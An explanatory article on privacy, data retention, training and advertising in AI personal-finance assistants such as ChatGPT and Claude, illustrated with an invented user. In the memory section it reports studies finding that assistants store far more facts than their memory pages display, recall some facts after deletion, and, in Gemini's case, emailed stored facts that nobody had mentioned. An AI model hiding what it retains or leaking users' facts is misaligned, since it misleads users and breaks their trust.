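# Privacy and the sale of data in AI services that hold conversations and financial records

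## What AI money assistants collect and who handles it

An AI money assistant is a chatbot or budgeting app that reads a person's financial records and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The records can include bank and card transactions, investment balances, credit reports, pay stubs and tax forms. Several large chatbots gained this ability in 2026, and the companies that run them now hold both people's transactions and their conversations about money.

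Dana, an invented user, works in a hospital laboratory. In early December she links her checking and savings accounts to an assistant and asks whether she can afford to quit in March. She adds that her manager has been impossible since she came back from medical leave, and that she hasn't told her husband. The assistant can do the arithmetic from her accounts, which show that she takes home $6,825 a month, spends $4,700 and has $14,100 saved, enough for three months without pay. It suggests that she first save enough to cover six months. At $2,125 a month, that takes until July, and she decides to wait.

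Her bank statements showed her pay, spending and balance, but not that she wants to quit her job, when, why, or what her husband doesn't know. If she had quit in March, her bank could have noticed in April, when the deposits stopped. The assistant's operator knew her plan and her reasons four months earlier. Because she has decided to stay for now, her transactions may never show that she considered leaving.

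One evening's exchange leaves several kinds of record:

| Term | Meaning | Dana's record |
|---|---|---|
| Personally identifiable information (PII) | Information that identifies a person, alone or combined with other information; statutes define their own versions, such as "personal information" and "personal data" | Dana Whitfield, 14 Alder Street, checking account ending 4471 |
| Conversation log | The stored text of a user's exchanges with an AI service, with attached files, times and account details | 3 December 2026, 21:14, user 88213: the question about quitting, the full reply, one attached pay stub |
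| Memory | Facts an AI service extracts from conversations or accounts and stores separately for later conversations | "Wants to leave her job; husband does not know" |
| Decision data | Records of what a person asked about a choice, what options or advice they received, and what they chose | Asked: quit in March? Advice: save six months of spending first. Chose: stay until July |

An AI money assistant can store the same fact in more than one kind of record. OpenAI's launch post for its finance feature, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), shows two replies to a request for help with saving. The reply without linked accounts lists general tips, while the reply with them mentions a $110,000 salary and about $1,620 spent on dining and drinks since February. Those figures came from linked accounts or earlier conversations, and the reply copies them into the conversation log,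 where they stay even if the user later disconnects the bank.

### The products in December 2026

OpenAI opened Finances in ChatGPT to US subscribers on its Pro plan on 15 May 2026 and added the Plus plan in June. US users on the free plan now have it too. OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, describes two connections, and a user can have either or both. Bank and brokerage account data comes through Plaid, a data aggregator, which connects bank accounts to apps and passes on the account data. Credit reports come from the credit bureau Experian. The page also covers Tax Checkup, which estimates a user's 2026 tax from typed answers and uploaded documents.

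Anthropic began a gradual US release of Claude Personal Finance, also built on Plaid, on 5 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) lists the fields Claude can read, citing Anthropic's help pages. Claude gets less data than ChatGPT. It can read an investment account's balance but not its holdings, and a loan's balance but not its interest rate.

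Perplexity, an AI search company, linked brokerage accounts in March and later added everyday bank accounts and loans, according to eMarketer's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis*. Keverenge notes in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026) that Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet. PYMNTS covers two smaller or later entrants, xAI's chatbot in *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) and an assistant named Instinct in *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026).

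Budgeting apps have also opened their records to chatbots. PocketSmith, which has more than 380,000 users, lets customers give Claude full access to their PocketSmith data, according to *PocketSmith Complete Access*, its listing in Anthropic's directory.

| Product | What it can read | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finances in ChatGPT, through Plaid | Balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, without full account numbers | OpenAI |
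| Finances in ChatGPT, through Experian | Credit report and score, including reported accounts, balances, credit limits, payment history and lenders' inquiries; alerts about new accounts or addresses | OpenAI |
| Finances in ChatGPT, Tax Checkup | Filing status, household, expected income, tax already paid; documents such as pay stubs | OpenAI |
| Claude Personal Finance | For up to 16 banks: account names and types, last four digits, balances, credit limits and up to 24 months of transactions | EconoTimes |
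| Perplexity | Checking, savings, credit card, loan and brokerage accounts | eMarketer |
| Gemini with Google Wallet | Spending | Keverenge |
| PocketSmith through Claude | Transactions, balances, categories, labels and saved searches | Anthropic |

The entries for linked accounts list the most data a product might receive. Some banks share balances but withhold full transaction histories, investment holdings or loan due dates, so two people who use the same product may disclose different amounts of data.

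Estimates of how many people use AI for their finances vary. When OpenAI launched Finances, it said more than 200 million people a month bring money questions to ChatGPT. Plaid ran a US survey in spring 2026, and its head of payments, Dammeir (2026), reported in *How AI is shifting customer expectations for fintech products* that more than half of Americans had used AI to manage their finances in the past year. eMarketer's *AI is increasingly part of how consumers manage their finances* puts the share at 55%, and Crowdfund Insider's *Fintech Apps and AI Tools are Transforming Money Management* adds that 35% consult general chatbots for money advice. But PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice*, from November, found that only about one in four consumers had used AI to manage money in the past year.

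Wording probably explains part of the gap, since Plaid's "financial tasks" include sorting out a customer service problem. Plaid also makes money from account links, so it has a reason to prefer the larger number. All of these figures count people who use AI for money matters, which doesn't require linking an account, so they are a poor guide to how many people have linked one, as Dana did.

### How the data gets in

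Dana's transactions arrived through an account link. In Plaid's version, according to the research firm Sacra, the app opens a Plaid window where the user picks a bank, signs in with their bank credentials, chooses which accounts to share and consents. The app then receives a token, a code that stands for the user's permission, and can use it to request data from Plaid.

When a user connects a bank account through Plaid, the bank releases records it already had. Plaid receives those records and knows which app asked for them. Some banks send the user to their own sign-in page, while for others the user types the bank username and password into Plaid's window. The assistant's operator, OpenAI or Anthropic, receives the account data but not the password.

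In *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, Plaid's chief technology officer, Robinson (2026), says that Plaid connects more than 12,000 institutions and also uses its own AI model to interpret the cryptic descriptions on bank transactions. Plaid trained that model on "de-identified data across the Plaid network", and Robinson credits it with classifying income 48% more accurately. Data is de-identified when it meets a particular statute's test for no longer being reasonably linkable to a person, but Robinson does not name the statute or the test. A person who links an account to get a budget may therefore also be supplying training data for a product that Plaid sells to other companies.

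The Experian connection involves fewer parties. Experian collects identity verification details on its own form and already holds the user's credit file. OpenAI receives the connection status and whatever credit data the user has authorised.

A third-party connector adds another company to the chain. The connector is software that lets an assistant query an outside service during a conversation, usually through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One example is Truthifi, whose founder, Blandford (2026), says in *Connect AI to Your Financial Accounts* that it reaches more than 18,000 US institutions through the aggregators Plaid, Yodlee and Morningstar's ByAllAccount. A balance goes from the bank to an aggregator, then to Truthifi, and then to Claude, ChatGPT or Perplexity. The connector company also receives the query that the assistant writes, such as a search for this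 year's Amazon purchases, but not necessarily the conversation that prompted it.

Some connector companies keep a lot of user data themselves. Era, a budgeting service, announced in May that it was the first personal finance connector in Claude's directory. Financial IT's *Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory* (2026), which carries the announcement, says that Era holds every linked account, transaction and recurring charge, plus a memory of the user's goals and preferences. Any compatible assistant can use that memory, so a goal that Dana discussed with Claude could appear in ChatGPT. She would have to approve each assistant first, since Era's *how to connect claude to your bank account* says that "nothing connects silently".

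Claude can also make changes in Era, such as creating rules that sort past and future transactions into new categories. Anthropic warns in its directory that it does not control which tools a connector's developer offers and cannot verify that they won't change. Someone checking a service that works through connectors must therefore read at least two privacy policies besides the aggregator's.

When users type messages or upload files, the assistant's operator receives everything in them directly, without an aggregator or connector in between. Users also fill gaps in the linked data this way. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, points out that Claude cannot see a user's mortgage rate. Anyone who wants advice on refinancing therefore has to type it in. OpenAI suggests that users tell ChatGPT about private loans and planned purchases, and its sample statements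 include "My rent is split with my partner" and a debt owed to the user's parents. Statements like these add the partner and parents to the record without anyone asking them.

Files may contain more information than the user has in mind. A pay stub uploaded for one figure usually also names the employer, and a tax form contains a Social Security number. When a user uploads documents during a Tax Checkup, ChatGPT adds a layer of encryption, extracts the information and aims to remove Social Security numbers before anything reaches the model. These protections don't cover files uploaded before the checkup started, files in other conversations, or information that ChatGPT retrieves through Gmail or a web browser.

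### What read-only access protects

The account links in ChatGPT, Claude and Instinct are read-only, so the assistant can fetch data but cannot give the bank instructions. Through Finances, ChatGPT cannot move money, pay bills, make trades or change retirement contributions. This safeguard prevents a model that makes a mistake, or an intruder who takes over the user's ChatGPT account, from emptying the bank account through the link.

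JPMorgan Chase will not let outside AI agents move money or pay bills from customer accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Bank of America has warned customers not to give AI assistants their passwords. A password can give an assistant far more access than a read-only link does. OpenAI's limits apply only to its own Finances feature, and third-party apps inside ChatGPT can support transactions, including trades.

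Read-only access does very little to protect privacy, because all of the exposure comes from reading the data. Stripe's guide for software developers, *Add financial insights to your agent*, lists only permissions that begin with the word "read", yet together they cover transactions, current balances, the name of the institution and the last four digits of the account. Stripe advises developers to request every available permission at the start so that customers need not authorise again later. Customers can also agree in advance to share accounts they have not yet added.

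Two years of Dana's transactions would show her pharmacy, her clinic, any donations to a church or a political party, and roughly where she was on most days. A company can collect all of this without being able to move her money. Describing its access as "read-only" therefore addresses the risk of theft but doesn't explain what the company does with its copy of the data.

### Why others would want decision data

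Transaction data already has buyers. Plaid says its newest credit score, which draws on cash flow in bank accounts, predicts 42% better than traditional credit data alone (Bacudo, 2026, *Plaid launches AI credit & fraud models for lenders*). The figure is Plaid's own, but it shows that lenders are paying for an earlier and more detailed view of whether someone can repay. Lenders could learn more from decision data. A lender that knew of Dana's plan would know that her salary might stop in July, while her cash flow still looked perfect.

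A retailer would like to know which product a shopper nearly bought and what put them off, because sales records contain only completed purchases. Investors have bought transaction data from Yodlee to estimate companies' sales, and they would see a rise in people asking how to cancel a subscription before they saw the lost revenue. A card issuer would pay well to advertise to people at the moment they choose a card. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026) reports that Experian, Synchrony and Klarna are betting that people now start their search for credit somewhere new.

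OpenAI has described a version of ChatGPT, with the tax and finance software company Intuit as partner, in which a user can get a credit card recommendation, see their approval odds and submit an application without leaving the chat. The operator of such a service would hold the user's question, the advice they received and the choice they made, whereas a bank sees only the application. Some buyers of this data would not need names. A lender deciding on a loan has to know that the record belongs to the applicant, but an investor could use a monthly count of people who asked about quitting.

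## Tracing what is kept and for how long

Privacy policies list data by category, so a user can rarely tell from them where a particular fact has gone. Tracing a single payment works better. The user, or an engineer at the company, lists every system that has received a record of the payment and notes who holds each copy, how long they keep it and what deletes it. The places to check are the data aggregator, the synced account data, the conversation, memory, uploaded files, estimates worked out from the data, copies held for safety or feedback, training sets and backups. If an answer is missing, the user knows what to ask the company.

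### One pharmacy payment in ChatGPT

Suppose Dana's assistant is ChatGPT. On 24 November she pays $46.20 at a pharmacy with her debit card. The pharmacy and her bank both record the payment, and nothing she does in ChatGPT affects their records. Plaid collects the transaction from the bank and passes it to OpenAI, which stores it with her other synced data.

On 4 December Dana asks why she spent more than usual last month. The reply mentions the $46.20 pharmacy payment, so the conversation log now contains it too. She explains that the payment was for a new migraine drug, which she will need every month, and ChatGPT saves the financial memory "Pays about $46 a month for migraine medication". The memory reveals a medical condition, whereas her bank statement showed only a pharmacy and an amount. She gives the reply a thumbs up. Later she starts a Tax Checkup and uploads the pharmacy receipt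 to see whether her medical costs are deductible, and ChatGPT includes the $46.20 in her tax estimate.

OpenAI sets out the rules for these copies in several help pages: the one on Finances, *Memory in ChatGPT*, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Together they give this result:

| Copy | How long it lasts | What deletes it |
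|---|---|---|
| Transaction at Plaid | Until Dana disconnects, then up to 30 days; Plaid may keep some information longer where the law requires or permits | Disconnecting Finances or removing the bank account; links to other apps need separate removal |
| Synced transaction at OpenAI | Until Dana disconnects, then up to 30 days | The same step |
| Conversation | Until Dana deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified chats and for security or legal reasons | Deleting the chat |
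| Financial memory | No expiry stated; OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days | Deleting it from the Finances page |
| General memory, if it also picked up the fact | No expiry stated for saved memories; details drawn from past chats go within 30 days of turning off "Reference chat history" | Deleting it in the Memory settings, along with the chat it came from |
| Receipt | No expiry stated | Deleting it under Finances > Taxes; a copy saved to the file Library needs separate deletion |
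| Tax estimate | No expiry stated; it survives deletion of the receipt | No separate step described |
| Safety copy | As long as security or legal reasons require; up to 30 days for temporary chats | Nothing the user can do |
| Feedback copy | No period stated | No separate step described |
| Training set | No period stated | Nothing after training; turning the setting off beforehand keeps new chats out, unless the user gives feedback |
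| Backup | Up to 30 more days for Library files, a period OpenAI gives in its rules for business workspaces | Expires without action |

If Dana disconnects her bank on 5 December, Plaid's copy and OpenAI's synced copy should be gone by 4 January 2027, but the conversation, the memory, the receipt and the estimate all stay. Disconnecting Experian is a separate step, which deletes OpenAI's copy of the credit report data within 30 days and leaves Experian's own file unchanged.

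To remove the payment from her records, Dana should delete the conversation and the memory at the same time, because deleting one leaves the other in place. If she deletes only the memory and later turns Memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in her history. Archiving a chat does not change how long OpenAI keeps it, and the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often without deleting the source.

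Dana could easily miss the tax estimate. A total for the year's medical costs reveals little about any one receipt if she has twenty, but if this was her only medical expense, the total shows exactly how much she paid.

Deleting the whole account covers most of the list. According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, the company deletes the user's data within 30 days, except for a limited set that the law requires or permits it to keep. The instructions don't include a step for Plaid, so Dana should disconnect her bank first.

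Users cannot control every copy of their chats. OpenAI does not state a maximum period for keeping chats held for security reasons, and a court can order a company to keep chats that users have deleted. OpenAI also stores content on its service providers' systems and may send those providers selected portions for data labelling and safety work. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may use remembered details to write a better query, so a search about migraine drugs could send some of those details to a search company.

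A temporary chat would have left fewer copies. It cannot read linked accounts, so Dana would have had to type in the $46.20 herself. It creates no memories, and OpenAI does not train on it, but OpenAI might have kept the chat for up to 30 days for safety.

### Limits of the Social Security number filter

The receipt probably does not contain Dana's Social Security number, but a W-2, the annual wage statement from her employer, does. Tax Checkup's filter for Social Security numbers limits only what the model reads. OpenAI does not say that it edits the stored file, so Dana should assume that the original still contains the number until she deletes it.

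OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "aims to" remove the numbers, so some may get through. It doesn't describe a similar step for the name, address, employer and wages on the same form. Because the filter works only inside the checkup, starting one in December would not remove the numbers from a W-2 that Dana put into an ordinary chat in November. She would have to delete the old file and chat, then upload the form again inside the checkup.

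### Who trains on the conversation

The general training setting in Dana's ChatGPT account also covers her finance conversations. It is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and she may never have opened it. While it is on, OpenAI may train on her chats and on remembered information.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for its finance feature. It has confirmed that conversations inside Claude's finance hub will not train its models, as Maxam (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds personal finance feature to Claude*. Ordinary Claude chats follow the user's setting, with the retention periods that Anthropic gives in *How long do you store my data?*

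| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Finance conversations | Follow the general training setting | No training on conversations inside the finance hub |
| User turns training off | No training on new conversations | No future training on new or earlier chats |
| User allows training | No period stated for training copies | Up to 5 years in de-identified form |
| User rates a reply | The whole conversation may be used for training, even after an opt-out | Anthropic keeps the related data for 5 years |
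| Safety system flags a chat | Kept as long as security or legal reasons require | Text for up to 2 years, classification scores for up to 7 |
| User deletes a chat | Deleted within 30 days, with exceptions | Deleted within 30 days, with exceptions |

The second row matters to anyone who opts out late, because OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations, whereas Anthropic also stops using older ones. By clicking thumbs up, Dana allowed OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, including the payment and the migraine, regardless of her training setting.

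OpenAI answers whether it trains on financial data by explaining its rule for conversations. This doesn't make clear whether it trains on synced transactions that never come up in a conversation.

Claude users need to know which chats the finance hub covers. If Dana pasted her bank statement into an ordinary chat, or asked about her spending through the PocketSmith connector, the ordinary rules would presumably apply. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses ordinary chats for training if the user allows it, if its systems flag the conversation for safety review, or if the user joins a programme that involves training. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its internal safety models even when the user has turned training off. Its retention periods for flagged chats and feedback include no exception for the finance hub.

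Neither company's setting applies to Plaid, which trains its own model on de-identified transactions, as Robinson described. ConductAtlas, which records companies' terms, found no way in Plaid's policy to opt out of AI training except by deleting the data or withdrawing consent. That is a third party's reading, so it is worth checking against the current policy.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using the versions in force in May 2025. The Stanford team sorted the terms by hand, mainly using the principles of California's privacy law, and concluded that all six companies trained on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in its chatbot.

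The team found no opt-out in Amazon's or Meta's documents and classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Google deleted chats after 18 months by default but kept chats for three years if human reviewers had read them. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from users' chats before training. The study measures what companies disclosed, so a company with good practices but a vague policy would do badly.

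In August 2025, shortly before the study came out, Anthropic announced that it would train on users' chats unless they opted out. It had trained only on the chats of users who opted in. Anthropic introduced the five-year retention period as part of the same change.

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said publicly that they reduce personal information in training data. OpenAI says only that it takes steps to do so. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before any review and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, according to *Who can view my conversations?* The separate rule for Claude's finance hub is also new, because the product did not exist in 2025. But OpenAI still trains on consumers' ChatGPT chats by default and keeps them until the user deletes them. The rules are also no easier to find. King and colleagues needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices,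 and tracing Dana's payment takes seven.

### Why deletion does not reach trained models

When a user deletes a chat, the company has to find its records, normally through the account and chat identifiers. De-identification removes that link. Suppose OpenAI copies Dana's conversation into a research dataset in mid-December and removes her user ID. If she deletes the chat in January, OpenAI can find the original but has no identifier that leads to the copy. This is why OpenAI exempts from deletion chats that it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from an account. The copy may still mention a hospital laboratory, a medical leave and a migraine drug, so removing the ID does not by itself make it anonymous.

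Deleting a conversation is harder once a model has been trained on it. A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, by small amounts as it processes text. Dana's conversation would affect many of those weights, as would millions of other documents, and the model has no separate record of her conversation that an engineer could delete. The company could retrain the model without it, at great expense, or try "unlearning" techniques, which are still unreliable. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) quotes draft guidance in which the UK Information Commissioner's Office accepted that erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

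King and colleagues cite three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to delete both personal data and the algorithms built with it, though none involved a large chatbot developer. A consumer who deletes a chat does not get a comparable remedy. Anthropic says that chat's data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

Language models memorise some of their training text, but a model is unlikely to repeat a single mention of a $46.20 payment word for word. Dana's training setting matters most before the conversation starts, because changing it afterwards cannot remove anything from a model that has already been trained.

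### Memory as a second store

Saved memories can last longer than the chats they came from, so their contents matter. Two research teams have examined what these memories contain, using ChatGPT histories that users exported and donated.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users, most of them in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without a detected command, such as "remember" or "store", in the preceding message. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% described the user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of the users, although OpenAI said in its documentation that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. An AI model labelled the memories,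 and its labels matched those of human annotators 74% of the time, so the shares for each type of content are approximate.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined a larger group of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with 179,057 conversations. Of these users, 766 had a total of 7,051 saved memories, and ChatGPT had created 95.36% of those memories without a detected request. Both studies would have missed requests in unusual wording, but they found almost the same result among very different users, so the finding seems reliable.

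Zaman and Hoque's figure for health disclosures, 41.11% of memories, is weaker. The same AI labeller gave 81.69% of memories the lowest risk score, which the study reserves for text that is general or contains no personal health data. The study's broad definition of a health disclosure probably explains much of the gap, because 62% of the disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation. If only the 18.31% of memories with higher scores are counted, health information was about as common in memories as in conversations, where the study found it in 21.31%.

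Zaman and Hoque also describe how memory changes the information. Their examples, which they reworded to protect users, include temporary symptoms that ChatGPT saved as continuing conditions. Similarly, if Dana stops taking the drug in February, the memory could still describe her as someone who pays for migraine medication every month.

Both studies cover the older design, in which ChatGPT kept a list of separate memories. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* describes a summary that OpenAI introduced in 2026 and that ChatGPT updates in the background. By September the summary was the default, according to Zaman and Hoque, and users could see individual memories only by switching back to the old system. As far as the researchers know, the data export no longer includes individual memories either. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details, so Dana could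 read all of it, find no mention of the pharmacy, and still not know whether ChatGPT remembers it.

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues used free accounts to test what personal information ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika could recall. In about 3,800 sessions, they gave the assistants 83 types of personal fact about each of two invented people during everyday tasks, and later questioned the assistants. In one test, they deleted the chats but left memory on, then compared what the memory page displayed with what the assistant could recall.

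ChatGPT stored 80.7% of the facts but displayed only 39.8% on its memory page. Claude stored 31.3% and displayed 25.3%. Claude stored the least of the five products but kept every financial fact, including income, net worth and credit score. Across all five, asking about each fact separately uncovered an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory page did.

When researchers pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this", the share of facts that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. A pharmacy email with the line "remember to collect your refill" might have a similar effect. In a separate test, Gemini sent emails disclosing stored facts that nobody had mentioned in that session, at a rate of 31.9%.

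The researchers then deleted both chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still disclosed the correct fact in 26.7% of its replies to direct questions and Copilot in 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. ChatGPT's answers included a history of ulcerative colitis, which would be hard to guess. The result shows that facts can still appear in replies two days after a user deletes them. OpenAI allows itself 30 days for deletion, so the result does not show that it missed its deadline. The study used only two invented people and did not test linked bank accounts, so the exact rates may not apply to Dana's financial memories.

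Dana should check again after 4 January, when the 30 days are over, and ask ChatGPT what it knows about her health spending. She should not name the drug, because that would put the name in a new conversation log.

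## What "we do not sell your data" covers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all said they do not sell users' data. Most people would take this to mean that no other company can pay for a record of what they said or bought. OpenAI puts "sell" in quotation marks in its policy because the word has a legal definition. That definition covers some exchanges that few people would call a sale and leaves out advertising practices that many would expect the promise to rule out.

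### Selling and sharing in law

Under section 1798.140 of California's Civil Code, a business sells personal information when it transfers the information, or makes it available, to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration". Consideration is whatever one side of a bargain gives the other, so a swap can be a sale even if nobody pays cash. In 2022 California's attorney general applied this definition to Sephora, a cosmetics chain that had told customers it did not sell personal information. Sephora let other companies track visitors to its website and got analytics and advertising benefits in return. It paid $1.2 million to settle the case.

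States define a sale of data differently. Virginia counts only exchanges for money, so trading data for something other than money could be a sale in California but not in Virginia. OpenAI's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2026) lists both among the 19 states whose laws require special disclosures in the company's privacy policy.

"Share" has a narrower meaning in California law than in ordinary speech. A business shares personal information when it gives that information to a third party for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which targets people based on what they did on other companies' sites, apps or services. This counts as sharing even if the business gets nothing in return.

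A company that stores or processes data for the business under a suitable contract is a service provider. The statute does not treat service providers as third parties, so giving them data is neither selling nor sharing. If a business keeps the data and uses it to choose ads itself, there is no transfer to define. Dana's records could go through all four processes:

| What happens | Legal category in California | Does "we do not sell" rule it out? |
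|---|---|---|
| A lender pays the assistant's operator for the names of people who may leave their jobs | Sale | Yes |
| The operator gives a social network a code for Dana's email address, to advertise its own product to her there | Sharing | No, unless the operator gets something of value for the data |
| A cloud company stores Dana's chats under contract | Disclosure to a service provider | No |
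| The operator uses Dana's chat to choose an ad to place below it | The operator's own use | No |

### Whose promise it is, and about which data

OpenAI's privacy policy defines "we" as OpenAI and its affiliates, the companies under common control with it, so its promise not to sell data does not bind Plaid or connector companies such as Truthifi and Era. The policy also excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers. If a budgeting app sends its users' questions to an OpenAI model, those users need a promise from the app's developer.

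OpenAI calls Experian its service provider for the credit feature in ChatGPT, but Experian also sells credit reports to lenders as part of its own business. OpenAI's promise not to sell data does not cover those sales.

The company that makes the promise can also change. OpenAI may transfer personal data to a successor in a merger or bankruptcy, and may disclose it to prospective buyers while they examine the company. California's privacy law does not count the transfer to a new owner as a sale if the new owner uses the data consistently with that law.

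The promise applies to "Personal Data". OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) includes "data from connected services" in that term, so the promise should cover Dana's linked transactions. It doesn't cover aggregated or de-identified data, which OpenAI may share with third parties for purposes such as improving its services. In the June 2025 wording, OpenAI mentioned only its own use of such data.

### How OpenAI's policy changed in 2026

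In the US state section of its *Korea privacy policy* (2025), OpenAI denied in June 2025 that it sold or shared personal data, and ruled out processing it for "targeted advertising". A side-by-side comparison in Askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* shows that the old US wording was the same.

OpenAI replaced it on 30 April 2026 with a version that kept "We don't 'sell' Personal Data" but dropped the other two denials. OpenAI also added that, depending on the user's choices, it might share limited data with "select marketing partners" to promote its own products on other companies' sites and apps. It acknowledged that some state laws call this targeted advertising or sharing for cross-context behavioral advertising.

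OpenAI's answer to the obvious worry is in a help page, *How We Promote OpenAI on Third-Party Properties*. OpenAI says there that it does not share conversations with these marketing partners, and does not share uploaded documents, images or other content to show people ads elsewhere. It does share:

- a cookie ID, which identifies a browser or device;
- an IP address;
- a hashed email address or phone number;
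- basic facts, such as whether someone signed up for the free plan or visited a page about an OpenAI product.

The page doesn't mention linked bank accounts. Nothing on the list suggests that OpenAI sends transaction records to marketing partners, but its denial mentions only conversations and uploads.

The identifiers hide a person's identity only from someone who has nothing to match them with, though OpenAI says they "don't show your real life identity". A hash function turns an email address into a string of letters and numbers, and always produces the same string for the same address. If Dana uses one address for ChatGPT and Instagram, Instagram can hash its users' addresses, find the matching string and know that the record is hers. OpenAI explains that partners can match the identifiers to a person's account. Without that match, a partner couldn't show the ad to the right person.

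The boundary between sharing and selling is also less clear than the policy suggests. OpenAI gets better-targeted advertising from the arrangement, and California's attorney general treated advertising benefits as consideration in the Sephora case. The contracts and other details may differ, so the case does not show that OpenAI sells data. But a company that denies selling data is relying on its own reading of a legal definition, which a regulator may interpret differently.

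Users can opt out under Settings > Data Controls > Marketing Privacy. The choice applies to the whole account if they are logged in, and otherwise only to that browser. OpenAI also honours Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share data. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*, WIRED found the setting already on in two free accounts but not for paying users. The sample is very small, so paying users may want to check their setting too.

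The version dated 10 September 2026, which was still on OpenAI's site in November, keeps the April position on selling and sharing but makes two changes about ads inside ChatGPT. In the 18 May policy, OpenAI wrote that it "may receive" information from advertisers, such as a user's purchases. It now writes that it does. It also added that it collects the ad history and interests of people on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription than Plus.

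### How ads in ChatGPT use conversations

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads can appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus or Pro. By late March the test had more than 600 advertisers and was earning at a rate of over $100 million a year, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

An advertiser supplies the ad and can add "context hints", which describe the conversations or topics where it would fit. OpenAI's page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, explains that these hints guide the matching but do not work as exact keywords. OpenAI's system then considers the user's current conversation. If ad personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memory and the user's earlier responses to ads. When several ads qualify, relevance and the advertisers' bids help decide which comes first.

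OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and not chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses. It also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A lender might learn that 12,000 people saw its ad and 90 clicked, but not that Dana was one of them. OpenAI earns money from the content of her conversation without transferring it, so it does not break its promise not to sell her data.

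A click on an ad can still reveal something about a user's conversation. Suppose a lender writes a hint about people planning time away from work, and Dana clicks the ad that appears. The lender can guess that the visitor was probably discussing that subject, and if she fills in an application, it can attach the guess to her name. The guess could be wrong, because hints are not exact keywords. The lender also sees any message she sends it through the ad.

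OpenAI says it uses information from advertisers to help measure and improve its services, including ads. If a retailer reports that a user bought something, OpenAI can add that purchase to the data it already holds about the user's decisions. "We do not sell your data" doesn't limit what a company collects. PPC Land reported in April that earlier versions of OpenAI's policy had not mentioned receiving this data from advertisers.

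The Marketing Privacy setting covers OpenAI's advertising on other sites. Ads inside ChatGPT have separate controls. Turning off personalisation does not stop OpenAI from using the current chat to choose those ads. A Free user can avoid ads altogether by accepting lower message limits and fewer features, or by paying for Plus or Pro. Temporary chats also have no ads.

European users get somewhat different terms. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) bases personalised ads on consent and does not list marketing partners among the recipients of personal data. But Free and Go users who refuse personalisation can still see generic ads chosen from the current chat, location and time of day.

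### Whether linked accounts can inform the ads

Finances is now open to Free and Go users, so a person can link a bank account and see ads in the same app. OpenAI has not explained how the two interact. Its Finances page does not mention ads, and its ads page does not mention Finances or connected accounts.

OpenAI's rules appear to let a finance conversation inform an ad. The ads page lists the current chat, "including personalized model responses", among the signals. A reply that tells Dana she has $14,100 saved is a personalised response, and OpenAI states no exception for replies that draw on bank data.

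The main possible exception is for sensitive topics, which ads are not eligible to appear near. OpenAI's examples are personal health, mental health and politics. Its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, referred to "sensitive or regulated topics", which could have included personal finance. The ads page now mentions only sensitive topics in that rule, and says that financial services companies may be eligible to advertise. Dana's conversation about migraine medication should therefore be free of ads. Her question about quitting could have an ad below it, unless OpenAI's system treats her mention of medical leave as a health topic.

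It is unclear whether OpenAI uses financial memories for ads. OpenAI describes them as "a dedicated type of memory used specifically to inform financial conversations", which suggests that it does not. But according to its ads page, memory can inform ads when the user's settings permit it, and the page does not exclude financial memories.

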